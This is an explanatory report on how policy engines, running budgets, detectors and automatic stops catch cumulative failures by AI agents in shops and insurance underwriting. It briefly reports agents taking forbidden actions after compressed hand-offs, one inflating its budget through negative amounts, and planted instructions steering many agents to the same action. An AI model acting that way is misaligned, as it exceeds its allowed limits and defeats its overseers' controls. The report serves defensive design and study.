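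For an organisation that runs agents, the one-day rule is a more useful model than a ban on deliberate splitting. It applies to a total whatever caused it, including ordinary volume or behaviour that an agent has learned. A ban may deter customers and employees, but when an agent pays 400 valid-looking claims, there is no intent to prove. The shop also has an advantage over a bank, because every refund refers to an order in the shop's records, so it can add up the refunds on one order without first finding out who the customer is.

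### Disclosures that together identify a person

Some harms that accumulate have no natural unit like dollars. In a loan application described by Kurady and colleagues, the income check, the amount requested and the debt-to-income ratio are each within their own limits. Together they would produce a risk score high enough for a referral, but no part of the system calculates it.

Disclosures can accumulate in the same way. Suppose an agent answers a supplier's questions about a customer who returned a faulty lamp. The shop has 100,000 customers, and its rule forbids the agent from revealing any fact that fits fewer than 500 of them. The agent reveals the customer's town in one message, the year of birth in another and the model of lamp in a third. Each fact fits about 1,000 customers, so the engine allows every message.

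If the three facts are independent, the town and year of birth together fit about ten people. All three facts fit the customer and, on average, only 0.1 other people. The chance that nobody else matches is roughly 90%, so a supplier with access to a customer list could probably identify the person from the combined messages, although no single message identified them.

Counting the disclosures would be a poor way to prevent the customer from being identified. The customer's town and nearest branch give almost the same information, so revealing both narrows the group little more than revealing one, while revealing the town and the customer's year of birth narrows it a great deal. The engine would therefore need to record which facts each recipient has received and estimate how many people fit the combination. The recipient may also know things that the shop doesn't, such as who complained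 online about a broken lamp.

A daily allowance, which can work for spending, is also unsuitable here. The supplier still has Monday's answer on Tuesday, so the engine has to keep counting it. If suppliers share what they know with each other, a separate record for each one understates the risk.

Asking for consent to each disclosure separately has the same weakness. Ekström and colleagues mention people who knowingly give away small pieces of information about themselves but would refuse if they knew how others could exploit the pieces together. A customer who agrees to share a town, and later a year of birth, hasn't necessarily agreed to be identifiable. A consent request would need to explain what the new fact reveals when combined with the earlier ones.

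## How the checked value can differ from the final one

In the previous examples, totals went over a limit because nothing checked them. A company can also apply the right check correctly, but to a number or a file that no longer represents the case. Kurady and colleagues, most of whom work for the vendor runctrl.ai, describe three ways this can happen in insurance underwriting, where an insurer decides whether to accept a customer and at what price. (Their fourth failure is the unchecked sum, as in the three $90 orders.) They constructed these examples too.

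### Losses that arrive after the check

An insurer requires an underwriting manager to look at any account with more than $250,000 of losses in the past five years before it quotes a price. The customer's documents arrive one after another.

1. An intake agent reads a loss run, which is an insurer's list of past claims, and correctly records $210,000 of losses.
2. The referral check compares $210,000 with the limit and sends the account for an automatic quote.
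3. Another document arrives with a closed claim for $75,000. A second agent reads it correctly and confirms that it falls within the five years. The total is now $285,000.
4. The software issues the quote, and no manager has looked at the account.

Kurady and colleagues call this threshold laundering, although nobody in the example is hiding anything. The referral check was missing the second claim, and the second agent had that claim but no referral rule. Both worked correctly, so making either more accurate wouldn't prevent the failure.

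The fix is to apply the same rule again when the decision takes effect, for example, when a refund goes out after waiting for a reviewer.

A simpler option is to run one check at the end, which would work for every quantity discussed here if the check can read the whole record. Kurady and colleagues accept that a final check works for a single quantity. They argue that no single position is late enough for an account, because its quantities become final at different steps: losses after intake, the premium after pricing, and the insured exposure after changes to the policy's terms. But their own solution is a check at commitment, when all three should be final. Their objection applies to a check that receives only one step's data.

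Running the check only at the end wastes some work, because the insurer would price accounts that a manager was always going to examine, so it's better to keep the early check and repeat it at the end. The software also has to prevent changes between the last check and the commitment, for example by locking the account record until both are complete. If another claim arrives after the quote has gone out, the insurer needs one more check before the contract becomes binding.

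Moving the check to the end doesn't help with the other two failures, because there it already comes last.

### Four exceptions that become one

In the second example, an account with three or more material exceptions has to go to someone more senior. An exception is a departure from the underwriting guidelines, and it is material if it is serious enough to matter. The software finds four possible exceptions, but three later steps each remove one, leaving one.

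| Step | What it did | Exceptions left |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | flagged an expired certificate, an address mismatch, an unclassified past loss and a discrepancy in floor area | 4 |
| Address clean-up | decided that two listed locations were the same property | 3 |
| Loss reconciliation | matched the past loss to a claim already on file | 2 |
| Materiality test | found the floor-area discrepancy within a 5% tolerance | 1 |
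| Escalation check | compared one exception with the threshold of three and didn't escalate | 1 |

Kurady and colleagues call this authority creep. The three middle steps are allowed to tidy the data but not to determine who handles the account, yet their combined changes do determine it. Any one removal would have left three exceptions, still enough to send the account to a senior person. The count falls below the threshold at the second removal, so which step seems responsible depends only on the order in which the steps ran.

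The example is less convincing than the general idea. Kurady and colleagues say that correcting a plain error isn't authority creep, because there is only one right answer. If the two locations are one property and the loss was already on file, the first two removals are corrections of that kind. The third applies a tolerance that the policy contains. The account may then have only one material exception, in which case the policy doesn't require escalation. A violation occurs only if someone applying the policy to the original evidence would count at least three material exceptions, perhaps because the two addresses could equally belong to neighbouring buildings.

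The fix is to recount the exceptions from the original evidence. The escalation check would receive all four flagged exceptions, with the documents behind them and the reason for each removal, and would apply the policy's definition of a material exception. It can't ignore every removal, because an account with one exception recorded three times would then count as having three and go to a senior underwriter.

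An insurer could have each step label its removals as corrections or judgements, and let only corrections reduce the count. If the address match and the floor area were both judgements, the count would be three and the account would be escalated. Someone would have to check a sample of the labels, because a judgement mislabelled as a correction would still reduce the count.

### One fact out of five

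A case can also reach the right person with most of the relevant facts missing. In the third example, an underwriter must review every flagged account before the insurer commits to it. The submission consists of emails, forms, loss runs and inspection reports. No later step reads it in full, and each one summarises the previous step's output.

| Fact in the submission | After adding outside data | After risk profiling | In the underwriter's file |
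|---|---|---|---|
| The type of business is unclear, and the possible types have very different rates | kept | kept | kept |
| Nobody has verified the sprinkler certificate | dropped | missing | missing |
| A large past loss is under investigation | kept | amount only ($180,000) | dropped |
| There was a gap between earlier insurers' cover | kept | dropped | missing |
| A lawsuit is pending | kept | dropped | missing |

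Each omission had a reason. The outside data already included a fire-protection class, so the certificate seemed unnecessary. The gap in cover and the lawsuit didn't correspond to any factor in the pricing. (The paper's table and text list different facts at the risk-profiling step, but both end with one fact.) The underwriter reads the file carefully and accepts an account they would have referred if they had seen the full submission.

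Kurady and colleagues call this context collapse. Each check can compare a summary only with the one before it, because the original submission is no longer available. The paper illustrates this with hypothetical drift scores of 0.06, 0.08 and 0.07 for the three hand-offs, each within the allowed tolerance, and 0.19 for the whole chain.

The paper argues that even the most sceptical underwriter would make the same decision, because they wouldn't see the missing facts. This is a little too strong, since a sceptical underwriter could ask for the original submission if the company had kept it. The proposed fix also requires the original submission, because a person or system uses it to decide the case again and compares the two decisions before the insurer commits.

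*Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (2026) describes a design in which a person has to authorise a recommendation before the software records the decision. The agent's output has fields for the recommendation, supporting facts and flags. Human authorisation isn't enough if the person reads only those fields, because a fact that the agent left out can't affect the authorisation.

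### How much summaries lose

The paper cites Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, as evidence that summaries lose context. In that study, language models summarised 300 sections of quarterly company filings and 297 transcripts of earnings calls to about 4–5% of their length. Two other models then judged whether each text supported a bearish, neutral or bullish view of the company. The judgement changed in 31.5% of cases when the models read the summary instead of the original filing, compared with 7.0% when they reread the original.

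Contextual facts, such as caveats and comparisons, made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% in the summaries. Lee and colleagues added the dropped context back to summaries that had changed the judgement. This restored the original judgement in 37% of those filings, compared with 16–19% when they added the same number of other facts. Missing context therefore seems to explain only part of the problem. Summaries of earnings calls lost much less context, yet 24.9% of the judgements still changed.

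This supports the claim that a summary can keep a loss and drop the words "under investigation". It doesn't show that losses build up along a chain, because each document was summarised only once. Kurady and colleagues also cite the study for their claim that longer summaries barely help. That claim rests on a smaller test, with 150 documents and one judging model, in which the rate of changed judgements stayed well above the rereading rate even with 40 bullet points. However, asking the summariser to keep caveats and comparisons cut the changes in filings from 31.5% to 21.2% without lengthening the summaries.

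Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested chains of agents that had to work out the hidden rules of 56 small text games. In the basic chain, eight agents each played one round and left the next agent a note of at most 300 characters. In a second version, the writer of each note could also read the full record of earlier rounds, but the next agent still received only the note. In a third, each agent received the full record instead of a note.

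The table shows gpt-6.1-sol's average scores out of 5 on the ten games where the basic chain lost most compared with a single agent that remembered everything.

| What each new agent received | Score |
|---|---|
| A note written from the previous note and one round | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length written from the full record | 3.47 |
| The full record | 4.29 |

Summarising summaries accounted for 70% of the loss for this model and 82% for gpt-6-astra, but only 40% for the weaker gpt-5.6-terra. The effect was smaller across all 56 games, where writing from the full record raised gpt-6.1-sol's score from 3.77 to 4.16. Asking the writer to keep a list of confirmed and open points hardly helped, but lengthening the notes to 1,500 characters raised the score on the ten games from 1.65 to 3.83. Space can therefore matter more in a chain of summaries than Kurady and colleagues suggest.

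Liu's agents had to discover the facts in the games, whereas the insurer's five facts were in the file from the start. Once a note stated a fact correctly, gpt-6.1-sol's next note also had it right 89% of the time. At that rate, about 3.5 of the five facts would survive three hand-offs, compared with one in the constructed example. This suggests that the example is a severe case, but the comparison is loose because each agent in the games could also see fresh evidence for a fact, and an insurer's software may drop facts that don't fit its forms.

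Qualifiers seem to be lost more easily than the facts they apply to. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) scored how well hand-offs preserved limits such as "for the scheduler only", from 0 for a complete loss to 1 for the exact words. The average was about 0.80 in summaries of any length and 0.57 in summaries of 25 words, while the facts needed for the task were almost fully preserved.

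*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied unmet requirements that should stop an action, such as a missing approval. A reviewing model had correctly identified the requirement in every case. After several rounds of compression, 97.2% of hand-offs no longer presented it as binding, and the next agent took the forbidden action in 31.9% of cases. The tasks were synthetic, one model response simulated all the rounds, and the acting agent was told to treat the hand-off as authoritative.

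In a separate test of 64 hand-offs, most of them damaged, Sun and colleagues found that restoring the full requirement cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero. A simulated permission lookup did the same without repairing the hand-offs. An exact requirement like this therefore belongs in the policy engine, which can look up the approval without relying on the summary.

Summaries that invent a permission appear to be much rarer. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) found unsupported authorisations in 0.1% of the summaries one model wrote for its successors and in 1.3% of another model's. The true rates may be higher, because AI readers examined only summaries that a rule had flagged.

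The problem also occurs outside agents and language models. *LLM as a Broken Telephone (2025)* found that text became distorted as models translated it repeatedly, though tighter prompts and less random output reduced the effect. In *Message Distortion in Information Cascades (2019)*, which predates today's models, summaries of summaries kept fewer key phrases than control summaries at every step, and a study's outcomes and conclusion were affected most.

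An insurer could lose less information by writing the underwriter's file from the original submission instead of the previous summary. This avoids the damage from repeated summarising, but a single summary can still change a decision. The file should also link to the submission and keep each qualifier in the same field as its fact, so that "$180,000" always appears with "under investigation".

### A detector that works from the full record

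Kurady and colleagues propose software that looks for all these failures in four stages.

1. It collects every event in order, including tool calls, approvals, file access and hand-offs between agents.
2. It rebuilds the state of the case from the original records and retrieves the policies that apply.
3. It tests whether each step followed its own rule and whether the whole sequence followed the company's policy.
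4. It identifies the type of failure when every step passes but the sequence doesn't.

For the first account, the detector would add up the losses again and compare the total, $285,000, with the limit. For the second, it would trace the count of one back to the four original exceptions. For the third, it would decide the case from the submission and compare the result with the decision that the underwriter's file supports. It must never use a partial history when the policy covers the whole case, or rely on a derived figure that it can recompute.

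The design produces verdicts and alerts, but preventing a wrong quote would also require an enforcement point that holds the quote until the detector returns a verdict. Kurady and colleagues report no detection results, so the paper doesn't show how many violations the detector would catch or how many false alarms it would raise.

The most basic of the detector's stated limits is that it can't recover deleted evidence. If the reconciliation step deletes a loss as a duplicate, nobody can later find out whether it really was a duplicate. Each step should therefore mark items as removed instead of deleting them, although privacy rules may restrict how long a company can store personal data.

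Subjective criteria are another difficulty. Software can add up losses, but deciding whether an exception is "material" takes judgement. A language model doing the recount might make the same mistake as the model that removed the exception. Kurady and colleagues therefore say the recount is sound only if whatever interprets the policy is independent of the original process and follows the policy's text, not learned precedent.

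The detector can also misread documents. It might put a claim on the wrong side of the five-year boundary or count a loss with two claim numbers twice. If the $75,000 claim were already included in the $210,000 under another number, the detector would wrongly report that the account had passed the limit.

Outside tools may send the detector no records, events from different computers may arrive in the wrong order, and an agent may rely on a memory that isn't in the log. In these cases the detector should return "unknown", as the monitor behind the consent ledger does.

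The work required depends on the failure. Rechecking the losses takes one sum and one comparison, but storing the full record and recomputing figures take more resources as cases get longer and policies cover more quantities. For context collapse, Kurady and colleagues concede that deciding again from the submission takes almost as much work as making the decision without automation.

An insurer could limit this expense by using the cost rule for escalation. Suppose a full rereading costs $200 and catches three quarters of wrong acceptances, and each wrong acceptance costs $20,000. Rereading then saves more than it costs when the chance of a wrong acceptance is above about 1.3%. The insurer could estimate that chance by rereading a random sample of accepted accounts.

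## Limits that keep a running total

An engine that knows how much an agent has already spent can stop the third of the three $90 office-supply orders. It stores a total T, and allows an action of amount a only if the budget B has room for it:

T + a ≤ B.

After the engine allows the action, it adds a to T. With $180 of a $250 daily budget already spent, the engine escalates or denies the third order, but a $60 order would still fit.

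This rule limits the agent's total spending however the agent divides it, so two $70 orders use as much of the budget as one $140 order. But the engine has to reject negative amounts. *Concordat* (2026), which describes software for running language-model agents, reports that an early version of the software accepted them, so an agent that gave another agent a negative share of its budget increased its own allowance.

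### A budget that resets at midnight

The simplest daily budget uses a fixed window, in which T returns to zero at a set time. If that time is midnight, an agent can spend $250 at 11:58 p.m. and another $250 at 12:02 a.m., a total of $500 in four minutes, without exceeding either day's budget.

A sliding window counts everything the agent spent in the previous 24 hours. At 12:02 a.m. the first $250 still counts, so the agent can't spend anything more until 11:58 p.m. The engine has to store every amount with its time, whereas a fixed window needs only one number. To use less storage, the engine can keep hourly subtotals and add up the current hour and the 24 before it. This method never misses recent spending, but it can count a purchase for up to an hour too long.

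An agent that spends $250 every day still spends $7,500 in 30 days. The operator can add a second budget of, for example, $2,000 for any 30 days, and require each order to fit both. But a good long-term figure is hard to choose. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) simulated a slow campaign against a company's purchasing agents. A budget that refilled in each of three periods let 72% of the campaign through. A single budget for the whole time, set at one and a half times the company's limit, either shut down purchasing or made no difference.

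### Two agents and one balance

The budget rule can fail when two agents spend at the same time. Suppose they share the $250 budget, have already spent $200, and each want to place a $40 order.

| Moment | What happens | Stored total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The check for agent A reads $200 | $200 |
| 2 | The check for agent B reads $200 | $200 |
| 3 | Both checks calculate $240 and allow the order | $200 |
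| 4 | The check for A saves $240 | $240 |
| 5 | The check for B saves $240 | $240 |

The agents have spent $280, which is $30 over the budget. The stored total is also $40 too low, so the engine would allow another $10 order.

This error is easy to make when the total sits outside the policy engine. Fernandez tried limiting the number of requests in Open Policy Agent and found that it worked if the calling software supplied the count. But that software also had to update the count, separately from the decision. His own engine decides first and records the request afterwards. He warns that copies of the engine can reach different decisions if their databases are briefly out of sync. Kaptein and colleagues say that Kyvvu's engine may miss violations for the same reason when many agents act at once.

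Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, tested the problem with budgets for language model fees. Agents that shared an unprotected counter exceeded the budget in all 30 trials. With a lock, which lets only one agent check and update the counter at a time, they never exceeded it in 30 trials. Khan also collected 110 reports of missing or failed budgets from public software projects, and 11 of the reports involved agents passing work and budget to one another. Because Khan searched for budget problems, the reports show that the problem recurs but not how common it is.

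Combining the check and the addition in a single database operation, such as "add $40 if the result is no more than $250", prevents this. The second agent's check then runs against a total of $240, and the order is refused.

### Reserving the amount before acting

An engine can't keep everyone else waiting while a payment goes through or a reviewer considers it. Instead, it can reserve the money:

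1. The engine checks that the amount spent, the amount already reserved and the new amount together fit the budget. In the same operation, it reserves the new amount.
2. The tool makes the payment.
3. If the payment succeeds, the engine moves the actual cost from "reserved" to "spent" and releases anything left over. If the payment never started, it releases the whole reservation.

The difficult case is a payment service that stops responding, because the money may or may not have gone out. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, charges the full reserved amount if there is no better measurement. Releasing the money could let the agent spend it twice. For the same reason, a reservation shouldn't expire after an hour unless it's certain that the payment never started. The engine must also detect repeated confirmations, or it will charge one payment twice.

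Reservations make part of the budget unavailable. If five $40 orders are waiting for a reviewer, only $50 of the $250 remains for other orders. The problem is worse when nobody knows the cost beforehand, as with a call to a language model. Khan's default method reserved roughly four to six times what the calls eventually cost. A closer estimate took about one to two seconds per call. Models that reason before answering were also harder to reserve for, because their providers charge for hidden reasoning that the limit on the answer's length doesn't cover. Refunds are easier to reserve for because the amount is already in the agent's proposal.

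Keeping the total in one place also limits how fast the engine can make decisions. Fernandez's engine handled about 920,000 requests a second with its records in memory, but only 470 when he added a delay of five milliseconds to each access. Even the slower rate is far more than a shop with 400 refunds a day needs.

### Privacy filters

Differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much published statistics reveal about individuals, precisely models such a budget. An analyst asks questions about a database and gets answers with random noise added. A question has a privacy loss of at most ε if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any set of answers by a factor of at most e^ε. For ε = 0.1, that factor is about 1.105. After ten such questions, the factors multiply to at most e¹, or about 2.72, so the total loss is at most 1.

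*Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016), by Rogers and colleagues, covers analysts who choose each question, and how much loss it may cause, after seeing the earlier answers. A privacy filter lets the analyst continue only while

ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ ≤ ε_g,

where ε_g is the total budget. If the next question would break the limit, the filter stops the analysis. An agent is in the same position as the analyst, since it can choose its next payment after learning which earlier ones succeeded.

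*DDUO* (2021), a paper on software that tracks privacy loss, says that when losses are simply added up, choosing questions along the way does not require a stricter limit than fixing them in advance. More elaborate calculations can allow more questions by accepting a small probability that the loss exceeds the budget. With these calculations, a filter for freely chosen questions has to be slightly stricter than a rule for a plan fixed in advance.

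An odometer reports the privacy loss so far without stopping the analysis. *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Renyi Filter* (2020) shows how to get similar information from a series of filters with rising limits, by noting when each one would have stopped the analysis. A shop could do the same with money by alerting a manager when 50% and then 80% of the budget has been used.

A filter can also use the loss that an answer actually caused. In one example from *An Information Hierarchy of Privacy Filters and Odometers* (2026), the filter stops after the first answer that causes any loss, which keeps the total within the budget. This resembles reserving the maximum amount for a payment and then charging the actual amount.

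Privacy filters wouldn't have protected the customer whose town, birth year and lamp model the agent gave to a supplier. Those facts were exact, and differential privacy puts no finite limit on what an exact answer can reveal. Adding random noise would protect the customer, but it could give the wrong town to a supplier that needs the right one.

### Fernandez's 500 transfers

Fernandez's engine counts requests instead of totaling dollars. It adds 15 points to the score if the agent has made the same kind of request on the same resource at least three times in five minutes, and 20 points if the agent has made more than ten requests in one minute. In his test of 500 transfers, these points raised the score from 35 past the approval limit of 39 and then to the denial limit of 70. A version without memory approved all 500 transfers.

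| Requests | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 35 | approved |
| 3–10 | 35 + 15 = 50 | escalated |
| 11–13 | 35 + 15 + 20 = 70 | denied |
| 14–500 | not needed | blocked temporarily after three denials |

The exact numbers depend partly on how Fernandez ran the test. He recorded each request before scoring it, but his specification requires scoring first. Under the specification, the first escalation would come at the fourth request and the first denial at the twelfth.

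He also gave every request the same timestamp, so none of them became too old to count. An agent that sent one request every three minutes would never make three within five minutes, so the same rules would approve all 500 in about 25 hours. The engine doesn't add up the amounts, so these rules would treat 500 transfers of $10 the same as 500 of $10,000. As in his other tests, he used a synthetic workload of his own.

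Another of his tests exposed a fault in the rules. An agent made 11 harmless reads of public data and then requested a transfer involving a sensitive resource. On its own, the transfer scored 50 and went to a person. After the reads, it scored 70 and the engine denied it, because the one-minute rule counted all of the agent's requests together.

Fernandez changed that rule to count each combination of agent, action and resource separately. The transfer then scored 50 again, and repeated transfers on one resource still led to a denial. But the narrower count is easier to avoid. An agent that made two low-risk transfers on each of 250 accounts could get 500 approvals without triggering either rule. Fernandez acknowledges that the new version has no rate limit across different resources.

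Counting separately for each agent leaves a similar gap. In a test where Fernandez had lowered the limits, N agents sharing one account received 2N approvals. Under his default settings, each agent would receive three approvals. He leaves limits across agents to the surrounding software for now but plans an extension that would count denials for each resource across all agents.

### Small overpayments that persist

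A budget for a busy shop has to leave room for ordinary variation, and a fault that makes refunds somewhat too large can stay within that room for weeks. The cumulative-sum rule, a method from industrial quality control, looks for such a shift. After each refund of amount x, the software updates a score:

S = max(0, S + x − k),

and raises an alarm when S is above h. The shop chooses k between its normal average refund and the average that it wants to detect. The limit h determines how much evidence it needs before the alarm.

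Suppose k = $65 and h = $300, and a fault makes the agent pay $95 on every claim. Each refund adds $30 to S. After ten refunds S is exactly $300, which isn't above the limit, and the eleventh raises it to $330 and sets off the alarm. By then the shop has paid $1,045. An ordinary $20 refund among them would have lowered S by $45 and delayed the alarm.

The zero in the formula stops a run of small refunds from offsetting later large ones. Without it, 100 refunds of $20 would take S down to −$4,500, and the agent would then have to pay 161 refunds of $95 before the alarm sounded.

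How often the rule raises a false alarm depends heavily on what legitimate refunds normally look like. Suppose every legitimate refund is either $35 or $95 and the amounts are independent. The table shows how long the rule runs on average before it raises a false alarm.

| Share of refunds at $95 | Average refund | Refunds before a false alarm | At 400 refunds a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | $50 | about 531,000 | 3.6 years |
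| One third | $55 | about 12,200 | one month |
| One half | $65 | 132 | one third of a day |

If customers start buying slightly more expensive lamps and the average refund rises from $50 to $55, false alarms become about 43 times as frequent. Lowering h finds faults sooner but makes false alarms more frequent still. With h = $150, the alarm comes at the sixth $95 refund, but if a third of legitimate refunds are $95, a false alarm also occurs about every 360 refunds. An alarm is therefore a reason to examine recent refunds but a poor reason to refuse the next customer.

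The rule also misses any shift that stays below k. If a thief knows that k is $65 and takes $60 at a time, S never rises above zero. A spending budget would eventually catch this, so the two checks work best together.

The cumulative-sum rule assumes that the thief doesn't react to it. Ekström and colleagues model a thief who steals at a rate that depends on how suspicious the owner currently is, and who can reduce that suspicion by pausing.

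Their solution has the owner act at a fixed level of suspicion as long as the cost M of shutting the thief out satisfies

M ≤ √π / (2√r),

where r is the discount rate and M is in units of the account's normal variation over one unit of time. For the shop whose daily refunds have a standard deviation of $500, with a discount rate of 5% a year, the limit is about $38,000. A shop that would lose more than this by suspending its refund agent would have to make the timing of the suspension partly random.

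### Whose total to keep

Every total belongs to something, such as an order or a customer, and that choice determines which payments the engine adds together.

| The total covers | Example of what it catches | Example of what it misses |
|---|---|---|
| One order | two $70 refunds for a lamp that cost $100 | one refund on each of many orders |
| One task | an agent that repeats a payment in one conversation | a customer who starts a new conversation |
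| One account | a customer who claims every week | a customer with four accounts |
| One person | the same customer across four accounts | accounts that the shop can't connect |
| One agent | a fault in that agent | the same fault in ten other agents |
| The organisation | many small losses that are large together | $500 of false claims by one customer |

The shop can keep several of these totals and require a refund to fit within the limit on each. The engine must then reserve the amount in every total or in none. Otherwise, a refund that fits the agent's budget but not the company's could leave money reserved for a payment that never happens. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's design checks the budgets of the agent, its workflow and the company in one operation. *Agent libOS* counts an agent's resource use against the agent and every process above it.

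Another approach is to divide the budget in advance. In *Concordat*, an agent that hands work to another also transfers part of its own budget, so an agent with $250 that passes on $100 keeps $150. The two can then spend without checking a shared total for every payment. But if the second agent needs only $10, the other $90 sits unused until it is returned.

Running totals for agents also need persistent identities. If an agent gets a new identifier and an empty record when it restarts, any fault that makes it restart will also reset its budget.

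### Fifty buyers and one price alert

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated a company with 50 purchasing agents. Each could place orders of up to $50,000, and the company would tolerate $250,000 in unrecoverable losses. A supplier's price alert then made all the agents much more likely to buy at once. With separate limits for each agent, every purchase passed its own check, yet the company exceeded its tolerance in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average.

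Ten agents stayed within the company's $250,000 tolerance, but 200 agents exceeded it by a factor of 9.7 and 1,000 agents by a factor of 48. The researchers kept the tolerance fixed as they added agents, so much of this growth follows from the set-up. The result still applies to a company that adds agents and forgets to adjust their individual limits.

A shared budget kept losses within $250,000 in all 300 runs. Each purchase was charged to the budget at 52% of its price rather than the full price, because the company could usually recover most of the money by cancelling or reselling. The actual loss would exceed 52% only one time in twenty. The average loss was 25% of the price, so the company typically lost only about half its tolerance.

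In a test that mixed refundable and non-refundable purchases, deducting each purchase's likely loss from the budget allowed 1.8 times as much business as deducting its full price. This works only if the loss estimates are right. Losses exceeded the limit in 77% of runs when attackers made non-refundable payments look refundable, and in 59% when the event that triggered the purchases also cut the company's recovery from 75% of the price to 25%. The engine should therefore take its estimates from a trusted description of the tool, and assume the highest plausible loss for any action it doesn't recognise.

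The simulation's agents react to the same alert by design. To check whether real agents do, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined recorded runs from AgentDojo and another public benchmark. In AgentDojo, a single planted instruction led to the same external action in an average of 84% of the runs that encountered it, even though the agents were working on different tasks. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) warns against setting a total limit as if a company's agents were independent. It describes two agents built on different models as safer than two otherwise identical agents built on the same one.

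### A risk budget for all agents

Kaptein and colleagues' risk budget works in a similar way for violations that have no price. The organisation adds up the violation probabilities of all running tasks and keeps the sum at or below a limit, B. If B is 0.1 and 40 tasks are running with a probability of 0.002 each, the sum is 0.08. A new task with a probability of 0.03 would raise it to 0.11, so at least one task would have to stop.

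Kaptein and colleagues leave the organisation to choose which task to stop. Refusing the newest is simple, but the newest might be an urgent refund while the other 40 are routine reports. Stopping the riskiest would protect more tasks, but the same difficult customers might always have to wait.

The budget also covers only the tasks running at a given moment. If each task takes ten minutes and a new one starts as soon as it ends, violation probabilities that always sum to 0.1 lead to about 14 expected violations a day. An organisation that wants at most one a day also needs to keep a running total of the probabilities.

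A one-in-ten chance of one violation adds as much to the sum as a one-in-a-thousand chance of 100 violations at once, though the 100 could be much harder to repair.

### The price of a wide total

A total that covers more people and agents catches more breaches of the limit, but it is also more likely to combine unrelated actions, such as the refunds of two housemates. A separate total for each account avoids this but lets one person exceed the limit by using several accounts.

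More careful matching reduces both errors, but even a low error rate produces many mistakes when the customer list is large. The shop's 100,000 customers form about five billion pairs. A program that wrongly joined one unrelated pair in a million would make about 5,000 false matches. The shop should therefore escalate when a total depends on an uncertain match, show the reviewer why the program joined the accounts, and let the reviewer separate them.

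Better matching needs more personal data, such as addresses, payment cards and customers' devices. The shop could replace card numbers with codes that only its own software can produce, and still see when two accounts share a card. If it stored only the sum of each person's refunds, it couldn't run a sliding window, and it couldn't undo a false match because it would no longer know which refunds belonged to whom. It therefore has to keep the individual entries at least as long as the window lasts.

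Refusals can leak information too. An agent that proposes payments of different sizes can work out how much of a shared budget remains, and so how much everyone else has spent. This matters where one department isn't supposed to know what another is spending. Even if the engine replies only that a payment needs approval, an agent that tries enough amounts will still learn roughly where the limit is.

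The most visible drawback is that innocent work stops when someone else has used up the budget. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's main simulation, the shared budget allowed all the ordinary purchases before the price alert but only 14% of the purchases the alert triggered. Once the money was gone, ordinary purchases also had to wait until the budget refilled. An attacker could cause this deliberately by getting one agent to spend the whole budget.

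A separate limit for each workflow helps keep a faulty one from using up the shared budget. When one workflow in the simulation malfunctioned under a single shared budget, a properly working one completed only 48% of its normal work. Limiting each workflow to 60% of the company's budget raised this to 89%, and total spending still stayed within the company's limit. The workflow limits can add up to more than the company's limit because every purchase has to fit within both its workflow's limit and the company's.

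People can also approve purchases after the budget has run out. With up to 50 such approvals in each period, the agents completed 93% of the ordinary purchases that came after the alert, and the company took on another $75,000 of possible losses. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler record these in a separate account and leave the ordinary budget unchanged. If a reviewer instead approved one urgent order by raising the limit from $250,000 to $300,000, the other 49 agents could use the rest of the increase without separate approval.

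## Stopping a system automatically and restarting it

An automatic stop halts a whole agent or system when a measure of its behaviour crosses a limit. A spending budget can block individual purchases, but the agent can keep proposing more. If a fault makes it propose hundreds of wrong actions an hour, some will probably fit the rules and go through.

### What trips a stop

The shop could base a stop on its losses, its error rate, the volume of refunds or the number of refusals.

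| Measure | Possible condition | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | wrong refunds found today exceed $1,000 | it trips only after the money has gone |
| Error rate | over 10% of the last 200 refund calls fail | a wrong refund that goes through counts as a success |
| Volume | over 100 refunds in ten minutes | a product recall looks like a fault |
| Repeated refusals | the engine denies five proposals in a row | an agent that stays just inside the rules never trips it |

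*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) combines several such conditions in a design for agents that maintain Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many computers. Each agent has budgets for tool calls, changes per time window and spending. The design also stops an agent and calls a person after repeated policy denials, after repeated failures to repair the same object, or when a change doesn't improve the signal that prompted it. For example, if restarting a slow server doesn't make it faster, a second restart is unlikely to help.

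The stop has to be automatic because people are often too slow to intervene. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of incidents, includes cases where agents completed consequential actions before anyone could reasonably have reacted.

### From slowing down to shutting down

| Response | What changes at the shop | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the agent | it can pay at most five refunds an hour | wrong refunds still go out, but fewer |
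| Suspend new actions | the enforcement point holds every new refund | the agent still answers customers |
| Revoke credentials | the payment service rejects the agent's calls, whatever route they take | the agent keeps running and can use any access that nobody revoked |
| Shut down | the agent's program ends | other systems carry on with instructions they already have |

Slowing a system is a suitable response to an uncertain alarm, because it does little harm if the alarm is false and gives someone time to investigate. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes tiered responses for markets where AI agents trade with one another, ranging from rate limits and higher transaction costs for particular agents to a pause of all non-essential activity.

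None of these responses recalls a payment that the agent has already sent. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch*, an opinion article, points out that after stopping an agent, a business still has to check whether each payment is pending, complete or possible to cancel. The shop should therefore keep its list of the payments the agent has started outside the agent, where a shutdown can't erase it.

A sudden stop can also leave a task half done, such as a delivery that the agent has cancelled but not yet rebooked. Stopping between steps avoids this. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes an agent that ran a series of chemistry calculations. After three consecutive failures, it announced that it would stop at a fourth. When the fourth failure occurred, the agent set a stop marker, and the software halted before the next step and saved the results. A missing graphics processor had caused the failures. The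 stop worked, but it relied on the agent to notice the problem and set the marker.

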